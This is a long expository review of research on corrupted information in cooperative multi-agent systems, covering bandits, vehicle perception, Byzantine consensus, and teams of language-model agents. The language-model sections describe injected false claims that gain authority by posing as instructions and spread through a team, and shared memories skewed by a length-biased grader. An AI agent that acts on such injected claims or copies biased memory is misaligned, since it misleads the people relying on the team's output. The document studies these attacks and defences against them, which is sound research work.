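Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, argues that the form in which agents share results matters a great deal. The setting is a bandit problem in which each choice returns several scores, such as speed and energy use, and a fixed rule combines them into one. An adversary can alter the rewards that agents observe, and its budget Γ limits the total change over the whole run. Changing a reward from 1 to 0 uses one unit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Shi's limits on the team's regret are

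$$\text{raw results: } \sqrt{KNT} + N\Gamma \qquad\qquad \text{summaries: } \sqrt{KNT} + \Gamma$$

A summary here is an agent's running total and count for each option. When agents send only recommendations, Shi derives the same limit as for summaries.

In the earlier bandit example, with ten agents, five options and 10,000 rounds, the first term is 707. A corruption budget of 500 can alter at most one result in 200 if each change is a full unit. With that budget, the formulas give a loss of 5,707 if the agents share raw results and 1,207 if they share summaries. Agents that learned alone would lose about 2,736 (2,236 plus 500). If the claim is right, agents would do better learning alone than sharing raw results once the budget passes about 170.

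Suppose the team has tried one option 1,000 times and the adversary has changed 50 of the rewards from 1 to 0. If the agents share raw results, each agent receives all 1,000 and calculates an average that is 0.05 too low. If they share summaries, each agent adds up ten totals and ten counts and gets the same average. Shi assumes that every broadcast arrives and that each result counts once, so a team using either method has the same averages after every round. If both teams follow the same rule, they make the same choices and lose the same amount.

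The gap comes from how the proof counts averages. It multiplies each corrupted result by the number of averages that include it. With raw sharing, ten agents hold ten identical averages, so the count is ten. With summaries, ten agents also hold ten identical averages, but Shi treats them as one "conceptual" estimator, so the count is one. The proof then uses the total across all the averages as the limit on the error in each of them. For an average of m results, the actual limit and the limit in the proof are

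$$\text{actual: } \frac{\Gamma}{m} \qquad\qquad \text{in the proof: } \frac{N\Gamma}{m}$$

The second limit is true but N times looser than it needs to be.

Shi's simulations, with 20 options and between 5 and 20 agents, show regret rising about N times as fast under raw sharing. The learning rule probably explains this. It adds the limit on corruption to each agent's margin for error, so agents that share raw results get a margin N times too wide and keep testing poor options for longer. If this explanation is right, the designer could eliminate the extra loss by giving both teams the same margin.

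Shi also tries to prove that the larger penalty is unavoidable with raw sharing, but the adversary in the proof may need more corruption than its budget Γ allows. The adversary lowers the rewards of the better of two options, which differ by a gap Δ, until the two look identical. Over H choices, this can require a total change of ΔH. The proof sets Δ at NΓ/(8H), so the total can reach NΓ/8, which for 20 agents is two and a half times the budget. Guaranteeing that the adversary stays within budget requires a gap N times smaller, and the unavoidable loss is then proportional to Γ instead of NΓ. The argument also doesn't depend on what agents share, since the disguised rewards look the same as raw results or as totals. If it worked, it would also apply to summaries and contradict Shi's own limit for them.

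For a fixed budget, both forms of sharing add a penalty of about Γ, so the N-fold penalty does not hold in general. Pooling still beats learning alone in the example, by 1,207 to 2,736. Likewise, when one of the ten agents had a faulty sensor, pooling spread the error without adding to it.

Real amplification occurs only when a receiver counts the same corrupted result several times, as in honest herding. Sharing labelled raw results prevents this, but sharing summaries doesn't, so the practical advice may be the opposite of Shi's. Sharing can also give an attacker more targets. Shi's adversary alters only what agents observe, but if an adversary can also tamper with messages, its budget may grow with the number of links.

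### What verified observations can do

Shi's other main result doesn't depend on the disputed count. If the adversary can alter a large enough share of all the results, no method can learn reliably from them, however the agents communicate. Shi then lets the team obtain a limited number of verified observations, which the adversary cannot touch. A drone might get one by flying low over a spot that a teammate has reported on. For K options whose best two differ by Δ, the number the team needs is roughly

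$$\nu \approx \frac{8K}{\Delta^2}\,\log(\ldots)$$

where the logarithm grows very slowly with the number of agents and rounds. The 8 comes from the proof's requirement that the uncertainty about each option be at most a quarter of the gap. Once the team has this many, it can identify the best option from verified data alone, and its further losses no longer depend on the amount of corruption. In Shi's simulations, regret fell sharply at about this point.

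A team that makes 100,000 choices among five options, with one score per choice and a 5 per cent risk of error, needs about 7,500 verified observations if the gap is 0.3, or 7.5 per cent of its choices. If the gap is only 0.1, it needs about 67,000, or 67 per cent, so verifying only some of the choices saves far less work.

This result is a strong argument for sharing verified information. Ten agents can split the 7,500 checks and do 750 each, while an agent relying only on its own checks would need about 6,400 of its 10,000 rounds to find the best option. The result assumes that verification never fails, so it would not apply if verifying meant looking again through the same faulty image software.

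### Vehicles that share sensor data

In cooperative perception, connected cars and roadside units exchange sensor data so that each car can detect things its own sensors cannot, such as a pedestrian behind a lorry. Engineers usually measure it by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when the system finds real objects and falls when it makes false detections.

Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, examined how much sharing data improves detection. On recordings from real junctions, data from one roadside unit raised a car's score for detecting other cars from 68.5 to 75.6. On a second set of real recordings, which also included pedestrians and trucks, the score rose from 21.2 to 35.8 in earlier published results.

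Honest sharing can also lower detection scores. *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025) tested detectors at a real junction they had not trained on. Detectors using only a vehicle's own sensors scored 18.3. Sharing partly processed data, the "features" inside a neural network, raised the score to 24.2. Sharing finished lists of detected objects lowered it to 11.1, apparently because the software had trouble matching entries for the same object across lists.

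The harm from false data depends mostly on whether somebody designed it to mislead. Zhao, Tang and Zhang added strong random noise to one partner's messages in a simulator. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) reports tests in which attackers adjusted their data to make the receiving car's detector fail. The last row of the table is for a different task, labelling every point on an overhead map as road, building, vehicle and so on, and its score measures overlap with the true map.

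| Simulated test | Own sensors only | Honest sharing | Corrupted sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise from one partner (Zhao and colleagues) | 88.4 | 94.8 | 94.1 |
| Data designed to mislead, object detection (*CP-uniGuard*) | 64.1 | 81.8 | 44.2 |
| Data designed to mislead, map labelling (*CP-uniGuard*) | 37.1 | 40.5 | 14.3 |

The software and test data differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Random noise removed about a ninth of the benefit of sharing, and the car still did much better than with its own sensors alone. Removing the noisy partner gave a slightly lower score, 93.9, so its messages still helped. Data designed to mislead the car made it do much worse than it would have alone. On real recordings, such data lowered the score from 59.4 to 36.6.

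These figures give a rough idea of how often attacks would have to happen before sharing stopped paying. If corrupted messages were present a fraction p of the time, sharing and not sharing would have the same average score when

$$p = \frac{\text{honest} - \text{own}}{\text{honest} - \text{corrupted}}$$

For object detection this is 47 per cent. For map labelling it is only 13 per cent, because sharing adds little to that task even when everyone is honest. Both are high rates of attack. With the defence that *CP-uniGuard* proposes, the detection score under attack was 80.4, almost the same as with honest sharing. But in the random-noise test, two methods meant to give less weight to untrustworthy partners lowered the score to 81.5 and 73.7, both worse than using no shared data at all, because they mostly suppressed honest partners.

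Zhao and colleagues warn that simulations like theirs make the system look better than it is. The simulator surrounds the car with partners that see the same objects, so the accurate views outvote a corrupted one. When the car has only one partner, no others can outvote that partner's corrupted view. On one large real road corridor, only about 6 per cent of vehicles were connected, and in one set of real recordings the car had no partner in range 27 per cent of the time.

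### From missed detections to collisions

An average score treats a missed parked car and a missed oncoming car alike, so it is a poor measure of danger. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) traced how false data affected the car's driving. In simulations where the car's reactions affected what happened next, false data that made a nearby vehicle seem to approach caused needless braking in 75 per cent of scenarios, and false data that hid a vehicle's approach raised the risk of collision in 40 per cent. The changes in each message were small, and existing defences detected fewer than 13 per cent of the attacks. A new defence that focuses on the objects that matter to the car's next move detected 58 to 84 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

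Authenticating messages would not have helped, because the attacker in these tests is a legitimate participant with a valid identity.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an even simpler example in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*. A simulated car was about to turn left across traffic and could not see an oncoming vehicle. When the researchers continuously removed that vehicle from the car's list of obstacles, the two collided. A car using only its own sensors would not have seen the vehicle either, but it could have treated the blocked view as a reason to wait. False shared data is more dangerous than missing data here because it makes the hidden part of the road appear clear.

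One lie of this kind barely affects a partner's record. A car that reports 100 objects correctly and hides one is right 99 per cent of the time, so a system that keeps one overall trust score per partner will keep trusting it. Liu and colleagues propose that once a partner's reports about an object have looked suspicious for a while, the system should score them separately. The partner's lowest score then limits how much the system trusts it overall. For one type of attack, this detected up to 96 percentage points more attackers than one older method and 67 more than another, with fewer false alarms. The method needs other vehicles that can see the same object, so it offers the least protection when only one partner can see it, which is also when sharing is most valuable.

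An agent that relies on its onboard sensors avoids false messages, but its own observations can still be corrupted. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Aouf, 2025) considers attacks on a car's own camera images as well as on the observations it receives. Wang, Wang and Aouf trained simulated cars to cross a junction together while allowing for the worst such distortion, and report that performance held up both with and without attacks. This suggests that shared data is vulnerable partly because agents are trained only on clean messages, much as the robot policies with a full view may have failed because they lacked practice with breakdowns.

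### How one error spreads through a team of language models

A vehicle combines sensor data by a fixed procedure, but a language-model agent interprets a teammate's message and writes a new one. The agent may correct, repeat or build on an error in the message it received.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in the way epidemiologists model an infection. They follow a single false claim through the team and let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on it in round t. In the next round,

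$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\left[1 - \prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\bigr)\right]$$

where the product covers all the agents j whose messages agent i reads. The first term is the chance that an agent that already relied on the claim still does, with δ as the rate at which agents drop it. The second is the chance that an agent takes it up from at least one of the others, where β is the chance of catching it from one agent that relies on it.

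The researchers fitted the two rates to records of real teams. In teams where every agent reads every other, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025. At those rates, if one agent in a team of five starts with the error, each of the other four relies on it with probability 37 per cent after one round, 73 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three. The spread is almost one-way because agents rarely drop the claim.

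Xie and colleagues derive a condition for a small error to grow, which is

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

Here ρ(A), the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly messages feed back into it. It is 4 for five agents that all read each other, 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers, and 0 for a one-way chain. The condition therefore implies that an error in a one-way chain never grows. This is true in a sense, but an error at the start can reach the final answer without growing, as long as it survives each step. With the fitted β of 0.92 for layered teams, it survives four steps about 72 per cent of the time. The full equation accounts for this, unlike the simple condition. The researchers describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis, and it is suitable for little more than that.

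### What the seeded error did

Xie and colleagues tested the model in six widely used systems for running teams of language models. In each system, they planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in teams with a reviewer.

How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two systems built around a central coordinator, an error that started with the coordinator reached every agent. When the error started with a worker, the infection rate was 15.9 per cent in one system and 9.7 per cent in the other. A coordinator thus limits the spread of its workers' mistakes but passes on its own. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that coordinators catch some errors, since that finding concerns mistakes made by workers.

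Xie and colleagues also report that delaying a correction increases the harm. Teams corrected at step 2 had gone through 1.0 contaminated rounds, compared with 3.9 for teams corrected at step 6. This measure counts the contaminated work done before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if late corrections worked perfectly. It shows that later corrections leave more work to redo, but not that agents resist them.

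A second set of experiments makes the first look less alarming. When the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom affected the final result. It succeeded less than 12 per cent of the time in most settings, and 47 per cent of the time in the worst. When the same kind of claim appeared to carry official authority or urgency, it succeeded 77 to 100 per cent of the time in most systems. The outdated notice also carried authority, because it was in an agent's instructions. The results therefore show that language-model teams are poor at questioning information that looks like an instruction, not that they believe whatever a teammate says.

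The researchers' defence checks messages as they pass between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It returns claims that contradict the record to the sender for correction, and in the stricter settings it looks up uncertain ones in a reference source. Averaged over the attacks, 89 to 94 per cent of runs ended without the false claim in the final result, compared with 32 per cent when agents were asked to check their own work.

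When the system flagged bad claims but did not block them, 3.1 per cent of runs escaped infection, only slightly more than the 2.2 per cent with no defence. One method that blocked whole messages kept the error out of 79 per cent of runs but produced a usable result in only 11 per cent. The strictest version of the new defence used about 58,000 tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes) for each safe result, compared with 13,000 for self-checking. It also had a reliable reference source, so, like Shi's verified observations, it depends on the team having something trustworthy to check against.

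Network shape and a single rate of spread are probably not enough to predict a team's vulnerability, because an agent that corrects one kind of error may amplify another. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how individual agents respond to different kinds of faulty input and used this to predict which teams would be harmed most. Across three models and six ways of organising a team, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A method that tried to predict the results directly reached 0.47.

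### Corrupted context behind a correct answer

The damage can also be missing from a team's final results. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, gave teams of agents medical cases and disasters to assess. Each agent had some private evidence, and all of them could see some shared context. The researchers added misleading facts to one agent's private evidence, to the shared context, or to both. They scored each team on its answer and on the record it produced, counting the true facts it kept and the false ones it removed.

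These are the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on medical cases that required private evidence.

| Information available | Accuracy of the record (0 to 1) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and reliable | 0.887 | 91.0% |
| Reliable, but split among agents | 0.583 | 79.7% |
| Split, with one agent's evidence misleading | 0.560 | 71.4% |
| Split, with the shared context misleading | 0.296 | 67.1% |
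| Split, with both misleading | 0.287 | 62.7% |

Splitting up reliable information already made the record much less accurate. One misleading agent then lowered its accuracy by only a further 0.023, while misleading shared context lowered it by 0.287. The effects on answers were much closer, at 8.3 points for the misleading agent and 12.6 points for the misleading shared context.

Part of the contrast in the records comes from the design. False facts in the shared context are in the record from the start, so the agents have to remove them, while false facts held by one agent harm the record only if the team lets them in. Wan and colleagues advise against comparing the sizes of the two effects in a related test, because they created the two kinds of false information differently. Still, the asymmetry also exists in real teams, where anything in a shared document starts out with everyone's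 implicit approval.

Newer models gave better answers without keeping much better records. On medical cases where the shared information was enough to answer the question, GPT-5 answered 86.2 per cent correctly with a record accuracy of 0.332. This seems to be because many questions don't involve the false facts. In tests with two models, false facts appeared in 61 to 72 per cent of the explanations for wrong answers and 14 to 19 per cent of the explanations for right ones.

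Errors in the shared record surface when someone uses it for another task. The researchers took 100 cases that a team had answered correctly despite false facts in its record, and asked for a full clinical plan based on that record. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on reliable information. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation, since a model can write two different plans from the same facts, but the test shows that a correct answer is weak evidence that the shared information behind it is sound. Similarly, a drone team could find the hiker in the north while its map still wrongly marks a southern ravine as searched, and nobody would notice the error until the next search.

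The timing of the shared context also mattered. Showing it to agents before they discussed their own evidence helped little when it was reliable and consistently hurt when it was corrupted, so it was safer to let them compare private evidence first. Wan and colleagues used this principle to build a defence that looks for the unreliable agent, checks each shared fact against the other agents' evidence, and then rebuilds the record. For GPT-4o on the cases in the table, the defence raised the accuracy of the record from 0.287 to 0.728, but correct answers rose only from 62.7 to 66.1 per cent. It is designed mainly for one misleading agent, but it also helped when several agents were misled.

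### Shared memory that outlasts its source

A false entry in a shared memory can mislead agents that join much later, whereas a false message does its harm during one task. *Memory Contagion* (2026) studies this with biased feedback. For example, if the program that grades an agent's work gives higher scores to long answers, the agent learns to write them, and its attempts go into a shared memory that other agents consult. A later agent imitates those attempts and starts to write long answers too, even though its own grader does not favor length.

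The effect appeared when 20 per cent of the stored entries were biased. The paper reports no observed safe threshold, but this doesn't mean a smaller share, such as 2 per cent, would do harm. The bias spread mainly through the content of the entries, and much less through how the system chose which ones to retrieve, so a better search function would not remove it. The effect did not occur in every system tested.

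Memory can go wrong even without a biased grader or an attacker. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) finds that agents that keep rewriting their stored lessons can get worse as they gain experience. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the same problems it had built its memory from. Small mistakes, such as a rule that is slightly too general, build up because each rewrite starts from the previous one.

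Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop that makes such mistakes hard to remove. An agent acts on a wrong rule and records what it did, and the record then seems to support the rule. Their remedy is to store only what happened and how it turned out, and to work out advice from those records anew for each task. This gave a higher success rate than the other kinds of memory they tested and used the fewest model calls on average.

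Their result need not conflict with the Minecraft experiment, in which merged lessons worked better than raw ones. The "raw" lessons in Minecraft were already conclusions written by agents, so that experiment compared two kinds of summary, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the underlying events. Both results also count against a general preference for summaries, since a team that has discarded the events cannot trace a bad rule to its source.

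When a team discovers a false entry, deleting it may not be enough, because other entries may depend on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory systems, notes that designs for shared memory usually leave open how to withdraw information and how to control where it spreads. Withdrawing a false entry and those that depend on it is much easier if every entry lists its sources.

Giving each agent a separate memory would contain the damage but lose the benefit of sharing. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), which tested agents that learn from the experience of other people's agents, finds that this benefit depends on how much relevant experience an agent already has and how reliable the shared evidence is. An agent new to a website has the most to gain from others' records, but it also has the least experience to help it notice errors in them. Some agents made mistakes even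 with accurate records, because they applied another user's preferences to their own user's task.

A memory also has to accept corrections. If a report says that a bridge has closed, but the stored entry says it is open, the report may be an attack or a real change. *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* (2026) tested existing memory systems and defences on attacks, real changes and ordinary tasks. None was more robust overall than a basic memory manager without special training, because any that did better in one category did worse in another. Training the manager on examples built from a single conversation improved results for all three models tested, though the trained manager still sometimes stored false information or missed real changes.

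## Can agents filter out corrupted information?

In the example of ten agents estimating wind speed, a single report that is 3 too high gives a plain average three times the error of an agent working alone. The simplest defence is a trimmed average, in which the team drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the other eight. A lie as large as 3 will be the highest report, so it disappears. The lowest honest report disappears too, which leaves the average slightly too high. If honest errors follow a bell curve, the lowest of nine is on average 0.149 too low, so the other eight add up to 0.149 too much and their average is off by

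$$\frac{0.149}{8} \approx 0.02$$

One liar can raise the typical error to at most 0.039, compared with 0.032 for ten honest agents and 0.10 for an agent alone. A larger lie does no more harm because the team still drops it, and a smaller lie pulls the average less. When nobody lies, trimming raises the typical error by less than 3 per cent.

The team has to drop as many reports from each end as there may be liars. If it guards against one liar and there are two, the second false report remains and the harm is again unlimited. If four of the ten agents give falsely high reports and the team drops four from each end, it keeps only the two highest of the six honest reports. The typical error is then 0.11, slightly larger than that of an agent working alone.

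### Trimming in a network

A trimmed average needs all the reports in one place. In a network where agents hear only their neighbours, a common method is W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced). Each agent starts with its own value and repeats four steps, where F is the number of liars it guards against:

1. It collects its neighbours' current values and compares them with its own.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are F or fewer.
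3. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
4. It replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

Suppose F is 1 and a drone estimates the wind speed at 10, while its neighbours send honest reports of 9, 11 and 12 and a false report of 40. The drone discards 40 as the highest value and 9 as the only value below its own, even though 9 was honest. It then averages 10, 11 and 12 to get 11.

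According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), the method's main advantage is that agents don't need to know the layout of the network or work out which agents are lying. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) explains that if the network is suitable, the honest agents converge on one value between their lowest and highest starting values, whatever the liars send. This guarantee is fairly weak, because honest drones that start with values from 9 to 12 might all end up at 12.

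The network must be (2F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with at least r neighbours outside that group. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) shows that having many links is not enough. For example, one group of five drones might start at 8 and another at 12, with each drone hearing the other four in its group and one in the other group. Each drone in the first group discards the single higher value it hears as a possible lie, and each drone in the second discards the single lower value. The groups never agree, even though every drone is honest. An attacker would have to disable five drones to cut this network in two, but it is only 1-robust, and guarding against one liar requires a 3-robust network.

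*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* describes this extra connectivity as the trade-off for a method that is easy to compute. It also reports that 2F-robustness is not always enough. In sparse networks, filtering can cut an agent off completely. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that a robot with very few neighbours may discard everything it receives, even with no attacker present. If F is 1 and a robot has one neighbour with a higher value and one with a lower value, it discards both and keeps only its own.

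Checking whether a network is robust enough is hard. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network. A direct check compares every pair of non-overlapping groups of agents, and there are 28,501 such pairs among ten agents and about 100 trillion among thirty. Designers can avoid the check by building the network from a pattern that mathematicians have proved robust. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) and its 2025 successor give patterns that use as few links as possible. Such patterns are less useful for drones, whose links change as they fly.

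### What trimming throws away

Trimming works when honest agents measure the same thing, because an unusual report is then probably bad. In a search, the unusual report may be the one that matters. Suppose one of four drones has detected the hiker in a cell five times and puts the probability that the hiker is there at 93 per cent. The others have never been near the cell and still put it at 0.04 per cent. The team discards the 93 per cent estimate, along with one of the low ones, and continues as if no drone had searched the cell. Sending a second drone to check would be better. Like the verified observations in Shi's bandit model, this takes some effort but does not depend on how many teammates already agree.

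Lying agents can also keep their messages inside the accepted range. This does little harm to a single estimate of wind speed, but learning agents average their parameters repeatedly, and Lee and Panagou note that such messages can bias what they learn. Honest agents make the problem worse because they do not all discard the same messages. Drone 1 may keep drone 2's values while drone 2 discards drone 1's. Some agents then have more influence than others, and the team learns to maximise an unevenly weighted version of its reward.

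### The impossibility result

A better filter could reduce these losses but not eliminate them. In *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, Su and Vaidya (2015) studied agents that each have their own cost for every possible decision. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee finding the decision with the lowest average cost to the honest agents if even one agent may be Byzantine.

In a small example, four drones have to choose a meeting point on a straight road, and each drone's penalty is the square of its distance from that point. The best point is then the average of the honest drones' positions. The drones report that they are at kilometres 0, 3, 6 and 9. The right answer is 3 if the drone reporting 9 is lying, and 6 if the drone reporting 0 is lying. The reports are identical in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer in both and must be wrong in at least one.

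Su and Vaidya also proved how close a team can get. With |N| honest agents and protection against f Byzantine ones, the number of honest agents certain to have any influence on the result is at most

$$|N| - f$$

They gave algorithms that reach this limit as long as fewer than a third of the agents are Byzantine. In a team of ten with three Byzantine agents, only four of the seven honest agents are guaranteed to influence the result. Even when all ten are honest, a team that guards against three Byzantine agents can guarantee influence to only seven.

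Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, extended both results to reinforcement learning. Each agent receives a private reward, and the team wants to know how well a policy does on average for its honest members. No method can guarantee a correct answer, even if every agent sees the complete state and can message every other agent, and even if the Byzantine agents act properly and lie only in their messages.

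The proofs cover teams whose honest members may want quite different things. Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, present an algorithm that finds the exact answer if, roughly, leaving out a few honest agents would not change the best decision. If the drones knew that all honest members preferred the same meeting point, reports of 6, 6, 6 and 9 would identify it as 6. Apart from noise, agents that measure the same wind speed come close to meeting this condition, but agents with different jobs usually do not.

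### Comparing copies of a message

In a September 2026 paper, Lee and Panagou recover the attack-free result by assuming a weaker attacker. Every agent is honest, and the attacker can alter or block at most F transmissions at each time step. Each agent updates its estimates from its own reward and sends them to its neighbours. In a second round, the neighbours pass on what they received, so an agent can get several copies of the same message, one directly from the sender and others through neighbours they share. It uses the most common version, but only if enough copies match.

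To withstand one altered transmission, every pair of agents must have either at least three such routes between them or none, and the pairs with three must link up the whole team. An agent accepts a message when two copies match. The attacker can create only one false copy, so a false message never gets through. It can spoil only one of the three true copies, so a true message always does. Pairs with one or two routes would cause trouble because the attacker could block one direction and leave the other open, which would bring back the lopsided averaging. In general, for a chosen number r greater than 2F,

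$$\text{routes} \ge r \ \text{ or } \ \text{routes} \le r-2F-1, \qquad \text{matching copies needed} = r-F$$

Under this condition, Lee and Panagou proved that the agents' estimates reach the same limits as they would without an attack and their policies settle into one of the attack-free equilibria. The proof applies to estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features, not to neural networks. The condition is also easy to check, because the number of basic steps grows with the cube of the number of agents, or about 27,000 steps for thirty agents.

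They tested the method with neural networks on ten simulated robots that learned to form a circle, using five random seeds. With one or two altered transmissions per step, the robots earned the same reward as robots that were not attacked. Trimmed averaging and another existing defence both settled at lower rewards. The attack was crude, since it added a positive offset to the parameters sent to one robot.

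In the network used to test protection against one altered transmission, the guarantee covers tampering with only about 1 per cent of transmissions. Three robots had links to everyone, which makes 24 links, and each link carries a transmission in both directions in both rounds, or 96 in total. Lee and Panagou note in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026), an earlier version from April, that relaying also makes traffic grow with the square of the number of neighbours. An agent with nine neighbours sends its own value nine times and may relay up to 81 others. That version needed four matching copies to withstand one attacked link, although the attacker could alter messages in both directions and choose a new link in each round.

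The most important condition is that every agent is honest. Matching copies show that a message arrived unaltered, but it may still be false. A drone with a scratched lens sends the same mistake by every route, so all the copies match. The method therefore does much the same job as a digital signature, except that it can also deliver a message when one route is blocked. It does not contradict the impossibility result, which concerns agents that lie.

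### Attacks on what agents do

Sun and Wang (August 2026) considered almost the opposite threat in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*. A central policy announces an action for every agent, but a fixed but unknown group of compromised agents can see the plan and do something else. The team accurately observes its own plan, the reward and the new state, but not which agents disobeyed or what they did. Filtering doesn't help because the harm comes from the agents' actions, and there is no false message to remove.

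The team aims for the policy with the highest guaranteed reward, meaning the reward it would still earn if the compromised agents did as much harm as they could. Sun and Wang designed a learner whose average reward approaches or exceeds this level over many attempts, without identifying the compromised agents. But the learner cannot show that its policy is safe. A compromised drone that has obeyed every order so far leaves the same record as an uncompromised one, so the team may earn full rewards while relying on that drone for a job where it could do great harm. Sun and Wang proved that no algorithm can rule this out from such feedback alone.

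| What the attacker controls | What the honest agents can achieve |
|---|---|
| A few transmissions, with every agent honest (Lee and Panagou) | The same result as without an attack |
| What some agents report, while their actions stay normal (Hairi and colleagues) | Agreement, but no guarantee of the honest agents' true average |
| What some agents do, while reports stay accurate (Sun and Wang) | Good average reward, but no proof that the policy is safe |

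### Learning whom to trust

Other filters learn what honest messages normally look like and give less weight to messages that don't fit. Their performance has been measured in tests but isn't guaranteed.

An early example is *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020). A Gaussian process is a statistical model of how closely values at nearby points should agree. Agents that are close together should see related things, so each agent uses the model to calculate the probability that each neighbour is truthful and multiplies that neighbour's message by the probability.

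In the first test, six agents each saw a small patch of a picture and had to decide together whether the picture showed a plane or a car. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the honest agents' accuracy for each way the sixth agent behaved.

| Sixth agent | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Faulty, with no aim | 74.2% | 74.6% |
| Manipulative, unaware of any filter | 50.2% | 75.2% |
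| Manipulative, keeps its messages in the normal range | 54.9% | 73.5% |
| Manipulative, knows exactly how the filter works | does not apply | 63.5% |

The filter removed nearly all the harm until the attacker knew how it worked. It also depended on a good estimate of the number of liars. In a team of eight with two liars, accuracy was 74.8 per cent when the filter allowed for two and 57.8 per cent when it allowed for only one. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, likewise warn that a learned filter can quickly become ineffective once attackers know about it and adapt. To counter this, they train the filter and the attacker against each other.

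In Mitchell and colleagues' second test, six agents had to cover a grid, and one of them sent misleading messages to gain more ground for itself. Early in the run, the team had covered 64 per cent as much as an honest team. The filter raised this to 92 per cent, or 80 per cent if the selfish agent had trained against it. The researchers also tried taking the median of the messages, the most extreme form of trimming. This cut an honest team's performance to 71 per cent, only slightly better than with no communication. Each agent saw a different part of the grid, so the median discarded most of the information in their messages.

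This filter only partly protects an agent whose own sensor is faulty. Neighbours can discount the faulty agent's messages, but its own observation also reaches its decision by a separate path with no trust weight. The reported accuracies cover only the honest agents, not the faulty one.

In *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies* (2025), Rudzītis and Chiumento of the University of Twente present a filter that designers can add to a policy after training. They tested it on three simulated drones flying in a V-formation in two dimensions. The filter learned from 100 normal flights how messages usually change from one step to the next. It then flagged messages that deviated from this pattern and replaced them with an average of recent messages.

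The filter spotted bad messages almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. But it reduced the drones' formation error by only 6.8 per cent on average. The reduction was 9.5 per cent for random noise, 6.8 per cent for a constant offset and 3.8 per cent for messages frozen at an old value. The replacement messages are probably the weak point, because an average of a moving drone's past positions lags behind the drone. Rudzītis and Chiumento did not test an attacker that imitates normal behaviour.

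The Twente filter focuses on incoming messages, while each drone's own position and speed come straight from its sensors. A drone works out its teammates' relative positions by comparing their reports with its own position. If that position is wrong, the drone misjudges where all its teammates are and goes to the wrong place, even when their messages are accurate.

Husain and Kaiser (2026), in *DGF-Asym*, published in November, let robots adjust how much they trust themselves as well as each other. The robots had to agree on the position of a goal that moved from time to time. Robot i combines its own observation zᵢ with its teammates' estimates ẑⱼ:

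$$\hat z_i = \omega_i z_i + (1-\omega_i)\,\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\hat z_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{10}{1+9e^{-U_{ij}}}$$

Here Uᵢⱼ measures how useful teammate j has been. The robot checks whose estimate from ten seconds ago, its own or j's, was closer to its current estimate. Teammate j gets a weight of about 4.5 if its estimate was two metres closer than the robot's, and about 0.15 if it was two metres further away. The self-weight ωᵢ starts at 0.5. It rises when teammates' estimates move towards the robot's broadcasts more than they used to, and falls when they do so less.

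Husain and Kaiser simulated five robots in a 50-metre square. At any time one of them had a faulty sensor that gave random positions, and the fault moved from robot to robot. The table compares the method with a version that weights all teammates equally and with two versions of an earlier method, AOL, over 40 episodes.

| | DGF-Asym | Equal weights | AOL-C | AOL-1P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median error of the team's estimate | 1.16 m | 4.39 m | 4.93 m | 5.26 m |
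| Episodes with an accurate estimate for 1 second | 85% | 42.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Episodes with an accurate estimate for 10 seconds | 82.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |

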